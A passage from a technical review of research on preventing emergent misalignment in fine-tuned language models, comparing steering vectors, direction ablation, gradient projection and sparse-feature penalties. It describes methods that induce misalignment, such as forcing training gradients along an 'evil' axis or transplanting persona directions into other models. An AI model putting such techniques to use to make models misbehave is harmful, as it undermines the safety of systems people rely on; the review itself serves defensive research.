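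Adding 5 along the trait axis brings the total to 5, which is 2 too high, so training pushes the model's own value down to −2. That value remains after the experimenters remove the addition. With a random vector, training instead pushes the model's own value on the random axis down to −5, but its value on the trait axis still climbs to 3, as it would with no defense.

Real activations have far more than two axes, so Grant and colleagues measured the pressure directly. The gradient of the training error with respect to an activation gives the direction in which a small change raises the error fastest, and the opposite direction lowers it fastest. They took the cosine between this error-lowering direction and the evil vector at layer 20, averaged over the tokens of 200 training examples. A positive value means training pushes towards evil.

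The average cosine between the gradient and the evil vector was 0.0122 without a defense and −0.0214 with the evil vector present, so the push along that direction reversed. The random vector shifted the gradient along its own direction even more than the evil vector did, but the data exerted almost no push along the random direction to reverse. These cosines are small, and even a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.017 in magnitude with any one token's gradient. But random cosines are negative as often as positive and largely cancel when averaged over many tokens, while those with the evil vector keep a consistent sign.

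The two-number example also matches what happens later in training. Once the model's own value has reached −2, the pressure should vanish as long as the vector is present. Removing the vector at that point leaves a gap of 5 to the target of 3, up from a gap of 3 at the start. In the real run, the cosine with the vector present shrank from −0.0226 to −0.0040, while the cosine without it grew from 0.0122 to 0.0308. This suggests that later fine-tuning the defended model on similar data without the vector would at first push it towards evil harder than training first pushed the original model.

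In the example, a model that is already evil, with a = 3, would also end at −2, so the end point doesn't depend on the start. Grant and colleagues took a model that already scored 91.7 and continued training it on the same evil data. With the evil vector at strength 2, it ended at about 30, which is 61.0 points below a copy that continued without a defense and close to the 33.3 of the model that started clean. The two starting points led to similar scores at every strength they tried from both. Preventative steering can therefore remove a trait as well as prevent it.

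Adding the vector lowered the prediction error on evil text only up to strength 1, with the lowest error at 0.75. At strength 2 the error was above the undefended level, yet the defense kept improving as the strength rose to 9. These measurements are hard to reconcile with the usual explanation, that the vector already supplies the trait and leaves the weights less to learn. If that fully explained the defense, adding the vector should lower the error, as inoculation prompts did.

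The link between error and pressure follows from the chain rule. If the experimenters add εv to every activation h, then

dL/dε = Σ ∇L·v

where L is the training error, ∇L is its gradient at each token and the sum runs over all tokens. The error stops falling exactly where the summed pressure along v changes sign. Below that strength the vector supplies part of what the data call for, and beyond it there is an excess that training has to cancel. Strength 2 lies beyond it, like adding 5 where the data call for 3.

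### Forcing the training signal up or down

A measured reversal could still be a side effect of whatever protects the model. To test whether the reversal itself matters, Grant and colleagues altered the gradient and left the activations alone. At the output of every layer, for every token, they split the direction that lowers the error into a part along a chosen axis and the rest. If the axis is (1, 0) and the direction is (3, 1), making the part along the axis negative gives (−3, 1), and deleting that part gives (0, 1). Making it positive leaves (3, 1) unchanged but would turn (−3, 1) into (3, 1).

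The table gives the mean "evil" score after training. Each model was trained for only one pass through the data, so these scores are not comparable with the earlier ones.

| Data and defense | Axis altered | Gradient left alone | Forced down | Forced up | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil answers, no vector | Evil | 90.0 | 0.5 | 96.1 | 89.6 |
| Evil answers, no vector | Random | 90.0 | 91.5 | 91.8 | 90.2 |
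| Evil answers, evil vector added | Evil | 23.6 | 0.4 | 91.5 | 43.2 |
| Evil answers, evil vector added | Random | 23.6 | 31.0 | 27.8 | 20.8 |
| Ordinary answers, no vector | Evil | 0.0 | 0.0 | 97.7 | 0.0 |

Forcing the gradient down along the evil axis almost completely prevented the trait, while doing the same along a random axis did not help. Forcing the gradient up along the evil axis produced an evil model even when the training answers were ordinary and harmless. The direction of the push along the evil axis therefore causally affects what the model becomes, which is the paper's best evidence that the evil vector is more than a convenient label.

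The manipulation is useful for experiments but would make a poor defense. Forcing the gradient up cut coherence from 89.4 to 31.0 in the model trained on evil answers. Forcing it down left coherence at 81.8 after one pass but at zero after three. In the two-number example, the push stops at −2, where the error is lowest. A forced push has no such stopping point, and the model's average position along the evil vector went from −22.8 to −859.8. An ordinary steering vector did the same damage in runs at strengths of 100 and above.

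### The trait survives when its gradient is deleted

Of the numbers in the table, 89.6 is the hardest to reconcile with any single-direction account. In the two-number example, deleting the gradient along the trait axis would keep a at 0, and the model would never become evil, but in the experiment the model became as evil as it would have without the intervention. So the strong version of the account, that training makes a model evil by pushing its activations along this one direction, is false for this model and this vector.

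One explanation is that many directions carry the trait, and the difference-of-means vector is only one of them. Luo and colleagues' anti-sycophancy experiments also suggest this, because vectors only loosely aligned with the real one had most of its effect.

Another is that deleting the gradient along an axis doesn't hold the activations still along it. Training changes weights, and each weight affects many tokens and directions at once. Grant and colleagues write the change in the activation at token t after one small step of plain gradient descent as approximately

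Δh(t) ≈ −η Σ J(t) J(s)ᵀ ∇L(s)

where η is the step size, the sum runs over all tokens s in the text, and the matrix J(t) records how the activation at token t responds to each weight. The product of the two matrices mixes directions. An activation can therefore move along the evil vector even when every gradient in the sum is perpendicular to it. Measuring how far the model had moved along the evil vector after training with deletion would help to separate the two explanations.

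Deleting the gradient along the evil axis also gives a rough idea of how much of the defense depends on that axis. With the evil vector added, the deletion raised the score from 23.6 to 43.2. The score without any defense was 90.0, so about 70% of the protection survived. The loss of the other 30% or so is probably not noise, because altering a random axis in the same way left the score between 20.8 and 31.0. But most of the evil vector's effect during training seems to work through other directions.

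Two other measurements are consistent with this. Grant and colleagues broke the change that the vector causes in the gradient into principal components. The largest accounted for 65.2% of the squared change, but its cosine with the evil vector was only 0.254. They calculated that less than 8% of the total squared change lies along the evil vector.

They also compared the activations of the trained models along the evil vector, with no vector added. The undefended model had moved 5.7 units towards evil from the original model's position, and the defended model had moved 7.0 units away from it. On a single-direction account the defended model should be at least as harmless as the original, which scored 0.0. It scored 33.3, so the remaining evil must come from somewhere other than this direction at this layer. (The positions are averages over the evil training texts, not over the model's own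 answers to the test questions.)

Projecting a persona direction out during training may still work. Projection deletes the gradient along the direction and also makes the direction unavailable to every later layer. Deleting only the gradient leaves the forward pass intact, so later layers can still use the direction.

### Random vectors on other traits and models

Grant and colleagues repeated parts of the experiment on six traits and four models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. Each of the other three models became less evil than its undefended copy when steered with its own evil vector, but all three still scored between 42 and 63 at the strengths selected using the capital-letters test.

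For evil, the random control on these three models tested only the gradient before training, not the behaviour afterwards. The evil vector reversed the gradient's push towards evil in all three models, while a random vector of equal length reversed it in none. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the random vector strengthened the push, raising the cosine from 0.0034 to 0.0140.

Full training runs on Qwen3-4B tested random vectors against two other traits, at strength 3. When the training answers imitated a pirate, the model scored 95.2 for pirate speech undefended, 89.2 with the random vector and 2.5 with the pirate vector. For hallucination, it scored 99.2 undefended, 99.4 with the random vector and 98.5 with the real one. A correctly labelled vector made with a standard recipe may therefore still fail to prevent the trait. The random vector did about as well as the real one for hallucination because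 neither had much effect.

The Qwen3-4B experiments also included an accidental control. The usual method needs evil answers from the model itself, but the judge found none among the 1,000 answers Qwen3-4B gave under the evil prompt, nearly all of which were refusals. The resulting vector separated refusals from normal answers, and it failed as a defense even though it was labeled "evil" and came from the right prompts. The experimenters then fed Qwen3-4B evil and helpful answers written by Qwen2.5-14B and computed a new vector from its activations. Adding this vector at inference made the model evil, and adding it during training cut the "evil" score from 90.4 to 42.2.

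The defense needs examples that fit their label, and somebody has to check that they do. The checks here were reading scores from a judge and steering the model to see what it did. But nobody had to know how Qwen3-4B represents evil, or why a vector built from another model's text should work.

### What one random draw can establish

Each of these training experiments used only one random vector, so the rank test cannot give a p-value below 1/2. Counting the pirate experiment as a second independent success lowers that only to 1/4. The argument therefore depends on the size of the gap, which is about 57 points for evil and 87 for pirate speech.

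In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, results differed by a few points between random vectors, and variation that small would not account for a gap of 57 points. But those vectors steered models that had already been trained, and nobody knows whether results vary as little when the weights can adapt to the vector during training.

More draws would have required little compute. A training run took about 15 minutes on one data-centre processor, so the nineteen draws needed for p = 0.05 would have taken less than five hours. The paper's whole pipeline involved roughly 450 training runs.

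The choice of controls limits the conclusion more than the number of draws does. The results with random and sycophancy vectors rule out the idea that any vector of the right length will work, and are evidence against the idea that any labelled vector will. But Grant and colleagues did not train with an unlabelled principal component, so it remains unclear whether the defender needs the label at all.

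These experiments also differ from emergent misalignment proper. They train on openly evil replies to everyday questions and then test for evil, so the choice of vector is obvious. With insecure code or bad medical advice, the harm in the data is narrow, and the defender has to guess which broad trait will follow. Such data may push the model less strongly along the evil axis, or mostly along some other axis. The sycophancy result gives some idea of how little a wrong guess would help, since a real persona vector for the wrong trait left about 95% of the problem in place.

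### New facts and harmless data

Researchers have also tested preventative steering on training data that contain nothing harmful, again with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct but with the vector added at every layer. In one experiment, they trained the model on 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, each phrased as 20 question-and-answer conversations. A model can't easily distinguish a new true fact from an invented one, so learning new facts could make it more likely to make facts up. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the facts from about 6% to 93% but also made the model hallucinate more.

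Adding the hallucination vector during training, at a strength of 1.25, brought hallucination back to its original level and left accuracy at 79%. Subtracting the vector from the finished model strongly enough to achieve the same reduction lowered accuracy to 37%. Subtraction also lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, while preventative steering preserved them.

Another experiment trained the model on good medical answers and on answers it had generated itself, neither of which makes a model evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucinate. Training with the evil vector left the "evil" score at zero, and the other two vectors lowered sycophancy and hallucination from their ordinary levels to about zero. MMLU scores barely changed. Counter-pressure predicts the drop, because if the data don't push the model along a trait axis, adding 5 along that axis drives the model's own value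 to −5, below where it began. Less hallucination is welcome, but the vector also changes a model that needed no protection, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, would miss many possible side effects.

Neither experiment included a random vector, so it is unclear how much of the 14-point loss in fact accuracy comes from opposing hallucination in particular and how much would come from adding any vector of that length at every layer. It is also unknown whether a random vector would have reduced hallucination. The hallucination result on Qwen3-4B is a reason not to assume that the answer for evil also holds for hallucination.

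## Random controls when the persona direction is removed

Concept ablation fine-tuning removes a chosen direction from a model's activations while the model trains on harmful data. Drake and Eberstadt tried this with a single labelled direction, then repeated the training with a random direction removed instead. They trained on insecure code. Unlike the openly evil answers in the preventative-steering experiments, these examples did not display the broad behaviour that the defense had to prevent.

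### Removing one direction during training

To find the persona direction, the experimenters first produced a misaligned model by training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the insecure code with rank-32 LoRA. They computed the direction as a difference-of-means vector from that model's misaligned and aligned answers. They then repeated the training from the original model, projecting the direction out in a band of late layers on every forward pass. They tested the finished model without the projection.

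With no defense, 4.75% of all answers were misaligned. Removing the persona direction lowered the rate to 1.6%, while the rate with a random direction removed was 4.4%. Models trained on code often answer ordinary questions in code, and a defense that merely encouraged this habit would also lower the rate. But the gap was about as wide among coherent prose answers, where the rate was 2.0% with the persona direction removed and 5.1% with the random one removed.

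The defended model still learned some of the narrow task. In a coding test, 8.0% of its code was insecure, against 10.4% for the model trained with the random projection. Drake and Eberstadt conclude that the narrow skill survived, but they also report about 28% for the undefended model. If the measurements are comparable, both projections removed most of the skill. That would be surprising for a random projection, which hardly changes the activations, so the figures may come from different tests.

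Nobody inspected any features to find this direction. According to Drake and Eberstadt, Casademunt and colleagues had searched principal components and sparse-autoencoder features for directions to remove, and had suggested a labelled vector without testing one. Drake and Eberstadt did choose layers based on how the direction behaved. In the late layers, LoRA training on insecure code moved activations towards the misaligned side, and training on secure code did not. But this only compares two datasets whose labels the experimenters already knew, and it doesn't require interpreting the direction.

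### One run and a weak control

Each of these rates comes from one training run and 800 answers. In whole answers, the undefended model gave 38 misaligned ones, the random control about 35 and the defended model about 13. If the answers were independent, the gap between the last two would be about three standard errors, which is too large to put down to luck in sampling answers. (They are not fully independent, since all 800 respond to the same eight questions.)

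Chance variation between training runs is harder to rule out. Drake and Eberstadt repeated their undefended LoRA training with several seeds, the numbers that fix its random choices. One of these runs produced a single misaligned answer among 251 coherent prose answers (0.4%), a lower rate than the defended model's 2.0%. The three arms may have shared a seed, which would cancel some of this variation, but a few repeated runs would be a much better test.

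The random control is also a weaker test than it looks, because projecting out a random direction removes very little of the activation. The 4.4% result therefore confirms that the training set-up doesn't suppress misalignment by itself, but it doesn't show whether removing some other heavily used direction would have worked just as well.

Nadaf's experiment on bad advice has the same gap, although its effect is far larger. Removing his persona subspace during training eliminated misalignment, while removing a random subspace of the same size left 27.5% of all answers misaligned, almost exactly the rate with no defense. He acknowledges that he did not match the two subspaces for how much of the activation their removal took away.

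He did test one rival explanation. His persona subspace overlaps with a direction that separates the model's usual assistant character from other characters, with a mean cosine of 0.565, so the projection might have worked by disturbing the assistant in general. When he removed the assistant direction from the subspace and repeated the training, misalignment was still 0.0%. This rules out only one alternative, but a more plausible one than a random subspace.

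### Removing the direction from a finished model

A defender can also leave training unchanged and project the direction out when the model is in use. Drake and Eberstadt tested this on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct after full fine-tuning on bad medical advice. They chose that model because it misbehaves often enough for a reduction to be visible. They derived the direction from the model's own misaligned and aligned answers.

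Removing the persona direction lowered misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8% of all answers. A random removal, matched for its effect on coherence, left the rate near 22%. The 9.8% comes from the band of layers where removal worked best, so it probably overstates the method's effect a little. Removing the direction at every layer lowered the rate to 3.1% but made the answers less coherent.

The experimenters then tried the persona direction from a model trained on insecure code, and the medical model kept misbehaving. This control is much more demanding than the random one because the same recipe had produced the code direction, and the judge had used the same definition of "misaligned" to label the answers. The code direction differed in its source model, which was trained on other data and with LoRA instead of full fine-tuning.

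A real persona vector can therefore be the wrong one to remove. Suppose a developer finds a "misalignment" direction in one incident and keeps it for later use. If the next harmful dataset misaligns the model through a different direction, removing the stored one would achieve nothing. This could happen even if the developer had named the trait correctly, written a good rubric and computed the averages without error, because they would still lack labelled examples from the right source.

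Removing the wrong direction can increase misalignment. In the Olmo-3.1-32B experiment from *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, removing the medical model's own direction cut its misalignment rate from 4.48% to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.28%. The code direction may have contained something that limited the medical model's misalignment, but no experiment has tested this.

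Directions do sometimes transfer between datasets. Nadaf describes 2025 work in which Soligo and colleagues took a direction from one misaligned model and removed it from two others trained on different data. Misalignment fell by 90% in one and 78% in the other. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* attributes the disagreement to format. Datasets of bad advice on different subjects all consist of a person asking for advice and a model giving it, and they produce similar directions, while code datasets look quite different. In support, the paper reports that rewriting bad medical advice as coding tasks with the same content produced a direction in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct that had a cosine of only 0.46 with the original.

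### How much the directions overlap

Cosines between persona directions can be misleading because activations vary far more along some axes than others. Two vectors that both have large components along the same high-variance axis will have a high cosine even if they have little else in common. The usual correction, called whitening, rescales the space so that activations vary equally in every direction.

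Suppose activations have two dimensions, with a typical spread of 10 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 99/101, or about 0.98, so they point in almost the same direction. Dividing each number by the spread on its axis turns them into (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular.

Drake and Eberstadt applied this correction to directions from four models. The training sets contained insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice, and dangerous advice on extreme sports.

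| Pair of training sets | Cosine after correction |
|---|---|
| Code and medical | 0.27 |
| Medical and financial | 0.12 |
| Code and sports | 0.11 |
| Medical and sports | 0.10 |
| Financial and sports | 0.04 |
| Code and financial | 0.03 |

Before correction, the cosine between the financial and sports directions was 0.57, so nearly all their apparent similarity came from uneven spread. All six corrected values are still higher than those for a direction unrelated to misalignment, which suggests that the four directions share something.

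Noise in the estimates does not fully explain the low values. When Drake and Eberstadt trained on insecure code with different seeds and recomputed the direction each time, the cosines between these directions were 0.75 to 0.84. Changing the dataset therefore changes the direction much more than changing the seed does. Drake and Eberstadt compared seeds only for code, so nobody knows whether the other three directions are equally stable.

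These figures do not fit well with the explanation based on format. The closest pair here is code and medical advice, whereas the three advice datasets should resemble one another most if format decided everything. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* reports the reverse order, with cosines of 0.77 between medical and financial directions and −0.04 between medical and code directions. Its figures come from a different model and are not corrected for uneven spread, so some of the similarity among advice datasets may be an artefact of the measurement. That would not explain why directions transferred between models in Soligo and colleagues' experiment.

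It may seem odd that the closest pair in the table is also the pair for which removal failed. Part of the reason is that removal needs a much closer match than addition. Let c be the cosine between the direction that matters and the one the experimenters use. Adding the substitute supplies a fraction c of the intended push. Removing the substitute takes away only a fraction c² of what lies along the direction that matters:

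| Cosine c | Share supplied by adding | Share taken away by removing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.014 (random) | 1.4% | 0.02% |
| 0.27 (code and medical) | 27% | 7% |
| 0.80 (same data, new seed) | 80% | 64% |

This is only a rough guide, because projection works in the original space and two of the cosines come from the rescaled space. It still shows why a persona vector that looks related may be useless for removal. It also means a direction from one training run may not fully match the next run on the same data, which could be one reason removal during training reduced misalignment without eliminating it.

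### Transplanting a direction into a related model

Removal experiments show that a behaviour depends on a direction. To test whether a direction can also produce the behaviour, Drake and Eberstadt took persona directions from models misaligned by training on insecure code and added them to the activations of related models that had never trained on such code. The donor and recipient models shared only their pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from general text.

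Across three training seeds, the transplants made an average of 2.83% of all answers misaligned, against about 1.1% for random directions. Two larger tests with 2,000 answers per condition show the raw counts:

| Recipient | Nothing added | Random direction | Persona direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, without instruction training | 11 | 18 | 71 |
| Model trained on secure code | 3 | 1 | 67 |

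The misaligned answers were spread over all eight test questions, and all were prose. In the base model, the experimenters also tried a sentiment direction, scaled to the same length, and it left misalignment at 0.38%. A labelled direction for an unrelated property therefore did not work either.

The effect is real but small. The experimenters had to choose an injection strength high enough to show the effect but low enough to keep the model coherent. They also left out a fourth seed, the undefended run with one misaligned answer in 251, because it had too few misaligned answers to average. Their result therefore applies only to training runs that had already become noticeably misaligned.

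The injection also fails in some models. In a later test, Drake and Eberstadt could not make two instruction-tuned models misbehave, even though they adjusted the strength for each recipient model. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, however, Nadaf raised the share of misaligned answers from zero to 0.3, 5.6, 19.8 and then 45.4% by increasing the strength of his persona subspace. A random vector of equal length had no effect at any strength. Nadaf used four directions from contrasting descriptions of the speaker, while Drake and Eberstadt used one from a misaligned model's answers. Nobody has tested whether this explains the different results.

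### What the labels supplied

The transplants and removal at use are good evidence that these directions affect behaviour and that the effect is specific to them. The evidence for the training defense is weaker, because it comes from one run per arm and a random control. Drake and Eberstadt used the more demanding control, removing another dataset's direction, only on the finished model and not during training on insecure code.

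At every stage, the experimenters found the direction with labels alone. A judge model marked answers as misaligned or aligned, and they computed the direction from the average activations for each group. Of the four senses of needing interpretability, this defense involves access to activations and a labelled contrast. It does not use interpretive selection or an account of training, although Drake and Eberstadt offer such an account to explain why it works.

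Another drawback of the labels is that they come from a model that has already gone wrong. A developer would have to train once without protection, notice the misbehaviour, collect enough bad answers and train again. By then the developer knows that the dataset is harmful and could discard it. The defense is worthwhile only if the data also teach something useful, or if the direction can be found in advance.

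It seems possible to find the persona direction before harmful fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt report that their direction already separated misaligned from aligned responses in the base model. Given one response of each kind, it ranked them correctly about 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Nadaf went further and computed his subspace entirely from a model that had not undergone harmful fine-tuning. His labels were two descriptions of the speaker, so the method doesn't always require a misaligned model, but someone still has to know which character to describe.

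### Why removal can work when deleting the gradient does not

Grant and colleagues deleted the part of the training gradient along their evil vector, and the model became just as evil as before. This seems to conflict with the success of projection, since both interventions stop training from pushing activations along the chosen direction.

The main difference is in the forward pass, where projection hides the direction from later layers and so limits what they can learn. Suppose a weight matrix W reads the projected activation h′. One step of plain gradient descent changes it by

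ΔW = −η δ h′ᵀ

where η is the step size and δ is the gradient at the matrix's output. Applying this change to the removed direction v̂ gives

ΔW v̂ = −η δ (h′·v̂) = 0

because h′ has no component along v̂. Training therefore can't teach the matrix a new response to the direction. When the experimenters later switch the projection off, the direction comes back, but the matrix has learned nothing new to do with it. (In practice, LoRA, the optimiser and the rescaling of activations between layers make this only approximately true.) Gradient deletion sets no such limit.

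The training data also differ. Every answer in Grant and colleagues' dataset is openly evil, so a model can't imitate the answers well without learning to be evil, and blocking one direction would push training to use another. But a model can write insecure code without adopting a bad character, so it can still fit the data when the persona is blocked. Drake and Eberstadt propose much the same explanation, based on measurements of the training error.

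The two teams also built their directions differently. Grant and colleagues used prompts that asked an unmodified model to be evil, while Drake and Eberstadt used answers from a model already trained on the harmful data. The second method is more likely to find the direction that this particular training uses. The outcome measures may also respond differently to the same change. The code experiment produced few misaligned answers, and a small shift towards better behaviour could move many of them past the judge's cut-off. The same shift would barely change a mean "evil" score of 90.

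Nadaf's results suggest that the forward pass matters most. He trained the same model on bad advice with two versions of his intervention. Removing the persona subspace from the activations eliminated misalignment, even though the harm in bad advice is far more obvious than in insecure code. Removing the same subspace from the weight gradients barely changed the misalignment rate, which was 26.6% of all answers with the intervention and 26.7% without it. Because both results come from one study, differences in data or in how the teams built their directions can't explain the contrast.

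The comparison is imperfect because the activation runs trained seven kinds of weight matrix and the gradient runs trained only two. The interventions also differed, since Nadaf altered the gradient of the weights and Grant and colleagues altered the gradient of the activations. A cleaner test would use the same model, dataset and trained matrices in every run, and compare projection with deletion of the activation gradient. It should be repeated on insecure code, where the model has an innocent way to learn the task, and on openly evil answers, where it does not. It should also be repeated on bad medical advice under full fine-tuning, since Drake and Eberstadt found that steering away from the persona direction during such training made misalignment worse.

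## Directions found without labels: principal components and sparse features

A labelled contrast can only find a trait that someone has already named. Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning using candidate directions from algorithms that need no trait labels, and decided afterwards which ones to remove. Interpretation could matter in choosing what to remove, because the main changes inside a model may include harmless changes in style or format as well as a persona.

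### Principal components of a fine-tuning change

Principal component analysis can list the main ways in which fine-tuning has changed a model. The experimenters run the same texts through the original and the fine-tuned model and subtract the activations at the same layer and token. This gives n difference vectors, δ₁ to δₙ. They subtract the average difference δ̄ from each one and compute the covariance matrix:

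C = (1/n) Σ (δᵢ − δ̄)(δᵢ − δ̄)ᵀ

The first principal component is the unit vector u for which uᵀCu, the variance of the differences along u, is largest. The second has the largest variance among the directions perpendicular to the first, and so on.

Suppose activations have three numbers, which measure bluntness of style, malice and subject matter, and fine-tuning changes them as follows on four texts:

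| Text | Style | Malice | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +12 | +4 | 0 |
| 2 | +12 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | +4 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average change is (6, 2, 0). After subtracting it, every style value is 6 or −6 and every malice value is 2 or −2. The variances are 36 and 4, and the two columns don't vary together. Style is therefore the first principal component, with 90% of the variance, and malice is the second, with 10%.

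The defender now repeats the training and projects some of these components out. An activation of (8, 3, 5) would change like this:

| Components removed | Activation left | What training can still change |
|---|---|---|
| First | (0, 3, 5) | Malice |
| First and second | (0, 0, 5) | Neither style nor malice |
| Second only, after inspection | (8, 0, 5) | Style |

If the defender removes only the top component, the model can still learn the persona. Removing both components prevents this, but it also stops the model from learning the blunt style, which the developer may have wanted. Inspection therefore matters most when the defender removes few directions. If the defender removes enough of them, an unlabelled method will probably block the persona too, and inspection only helps preserve the harmless changes.

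Style could well come first in a real model. Nadaf built separate subspaces for persona and for writing style in four subjects and measured how well each kind agreed across subjects, where 1 means identical subspaces and random ones score about 0.0008. Style scored 0.801 and persona 0.513. A formal register looks much the same in medicine and in code, so a method that favours changes common to many texts may list it first. (His subspaces come from contrasting prompts in an unmodified model, so they don't show directly what fine-tuning changes most.)

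A better comparison model can remove some of the style. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) compared each misaligned model with a sibling trained on good answers from the same field. This cancels whatever both models learned, such as the format of the answers. The paper used sparse features, but the same subtraction would help principal components. In the example, if the sibling's style had changed by the same amounts, only malice would remain, and it would become the first component. The method does need another kind of label, since somebody has to know which of the two datasets is the bad one.

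Centring can also hide the change that the analysis is meant to find. If fine-tuning had raised malice by exactly 2 on every text, subtracting the average would have left no variance along that axis, and the analysis would have missed the increase. Anyone who uses principal components on differences should therefore also check the average change.

### Concept ablation fine-tuning in later accounts

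Drake and Eberstadt report that concept ablation fine-tuning reduced misalignment from insecure code roughly tenfold on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, using directions from principal components, and about sixfold on Mistral-Small-24B. They call their search for directions an "interpretability sweep", meaning that they chose among candidates based on what each appeared to represent.

Their own single labelled direction, which needed no such sweep, reduced misalignment about threefold. This comparison doesn't show that inspection made the difference, because the experiments used different models, and one removed a set of directions while the other removed only one. Removing more directions takes away more of whatever carries the trait, whether or not anyone has inspected them. The tenfold figure shows that the method worked with inspected directions, but not that inspection was necessary.

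### Inspected components against unlabelled ones

A direct test would start with a fixed list of candidates, such as the first ten principal components. In one arm, a person examines all ten and picks three to remove during training. In the other, the experimenters remove three without examining any, either the first three by variance or three at random. The model, data, layers and number of directions stay the same. The experimenters then compare how misaligned each model is and how well it has learned its narrow task.

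The experimenters need to test several random sets of components, and averaging the results could mislead. If only one of the ten components carries the persona, a random three will include it 30% of the time. The average would then look like a modest improvement even if each set either worked or failed completely. There are 120 ways to choose three components from ten, and the experimenters would need to test at least nineteen of them to reach p = 0.05.

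The accounts consulted, including Drake and Eberstadt's, do not include this comparison for concept ablation fine-tuning. It is the most important missing experiment on the question because it varies only inspection.

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares its method, GRASP, which finds directions without labels, with concept ablation fine-tuning using either principal components or sparse features. The comparison uses a coding model with 32 billion parameters. After three passes through the insecure code, the GRASP model gave no misaligned answers under either of two scoring protocols. It scored 92.3% on a test of whether it had learned to write insecure code, against 93.9% for the undefended model and 39.9% for the model before fine-tuning. GRASP did better than either version of concept ablation on both measures.

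GRASP outperformed concept ablation without anyone inspecting its directions, which suggests that inspection is not essential. But GRASP also projects directions out of the gradient during training, whereas concept ablation projects them out of the activations, so its advantage could come from that difference and not from how the directions were chosen.

GRASP's success with gradient projection is surprising, because misalignment hardly changed when Nadaf removed his labelled persona subspace from the weight gradients. He trained a smaller model on bad advice, so the difference in data may explain the different results. Or GRASP may have found directions that his labelled contrast missed. Removing GRASP's directions from the activations, and comparing the effect with that of removing the same number of inspected directions, would help distinguish these explanations.

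The same paper reports a similar test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on bad medical advice. Projecting out a direction from singular value decomposition, the matrix calculation behind principal components, during fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment without disturbing what the model had learned about its narrow task. This is some evidence that a direction can work before anyone has interpreted it. However, the undefended model's misalignment was below 3% on both protocols, so there was little to prevent.

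*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tracks a model along seven labelled trait directions during training and compares them with a baseline of seven unlabelled directions. The unlabelled directions are the first seven principal components of the shifts in average activation, recorded at each checkpoint across four datasets. A regression then relates the model's position along the directions to the measured rate of emergent misalignment, so even the unlabelled version uses behavioural labels. A defense could match the number of labelled and unlabelled directions in the same way without using the regression.

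### Sparse autoencoders and the "toxic persona"

A principal component need not correspond to a single concept. Components have to be perpendicular, and there can't be more of them than there are numbers in an activation. A sparse autoencoder has neither restriction. Its encoder turns an activation h into a long list of feature activations z₁, z₂ and so on, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the original from those few:

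h ≈ b + Σ zₖdₖ

Here dₖ is the direction for feature k, and b is a fixed offset. Researchers can read the texts on which feature k is most active, or add dₖ to the model's activations and see how its answers change.

The formula also shows what a labelled vector contains. Averaging it over evil answers, averaging it over helpful ones and subtracting gives

v ≈ Σ (mean zₖ, evil − mean zₖ, helpful) dₖ

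A difference-of-means vector is approximately a weighted sum of every feature that differs between the two groups of answers, whether or not the feature affects behaviour. Features that are weaker in the evil answers have negative weights.

Wang and colleagues looked for features that cause misalignment, using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features for a middle layer of GPT-4o. They measured each feature's average activation on 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, and took the 1,000 features that had risen most. They then added each of these to the original model, adjusting the strength so that at most 10% of answers became incoherent, and kept the ten that made the model most misaligned. Subtracting these ten features from misaligned models reduced the misbehaviour.

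The researchers interpreted and named the ten features only after selecting them with steering and a grader. To do this, they looked at the texts that activated each feature most, with the help of a language model. The "toxic persona" feature had the tenth-largest rise in activation but the strongest control over misalignment. Because the selection didn't depend on the interpretation, a defender who knew the feature only by its number could have used it in the same way.

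In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the other end of the ranking, the 1,000 features whose activation fell most after training on bad advice. Adding some of them back realigned the misaligned models. The feature that had fallen most worked best, keeping both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in every misaligned model. The misalignment figure counts only coherent answers, because the grading procedure redraws incoherent ones. This feature is most active on explanatory, instructional web pages and on the marker that opens an assistant's reply, so OpenAI calls it an "assistant persona".

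Many of the features that realigned the models did little to misalign the original model when subtracted. OpenAI therefore distinguishes features that actively drive misalignment from features that protect against it, and suggests that a defense could suppress the first kind or restore the second. The ordinary labelled method may unintentionally do some of both, because it subtracts the helpful average from the evil average.

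Several of the ten strongest features were about answering questions and giving advice, but the others included grief-filled notices, quotations in official announcements, and formal legal or financial documents. Someone choosing features for a defense by their descriptions would probably have passed over these others, and only steering showed that they could realign the models.

### BLOCK-EM: penalising chosen features

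In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) turned this kind of search into a defense used during training. They started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a copy misaligned by fine-tuning on bad financial advice. They used an existing autoencoder with about 131,000 features at layer 20.

The selection has three stages, all on the 44 prompts from Wang and colleagues:

1. Rank the features by how much their average activation changed, and keep the 250 largest rises and the 250 largest falls.
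2. Steer the original model along each feature to see whether it becomes misaligned, steer the misaligned model the other way to see whether it recovers, and keep about 80 features with the largest combined effect.
3. Vary the strength for each remaining feature, discard settings that make more than 10% of answers incoherent, and keep the 20 features that work best within that limit.

A program can do all of this with a judge model, without anyone reading what a feature responds to. At one answer per prompt, the second stage alone needs 44,000 answers, and the third needs roughly 100,000 more. Computing a labelled vector takes far less compute. However, the 20 features can be reused once found, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu have released theirs.

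They then fine-tune the original model again with a penalty added to the training error:

L = L(task) + λ · mean[ Σ₊ max(0, z − z₀)² + Σ₋ max(0, z₀ − z)² ]

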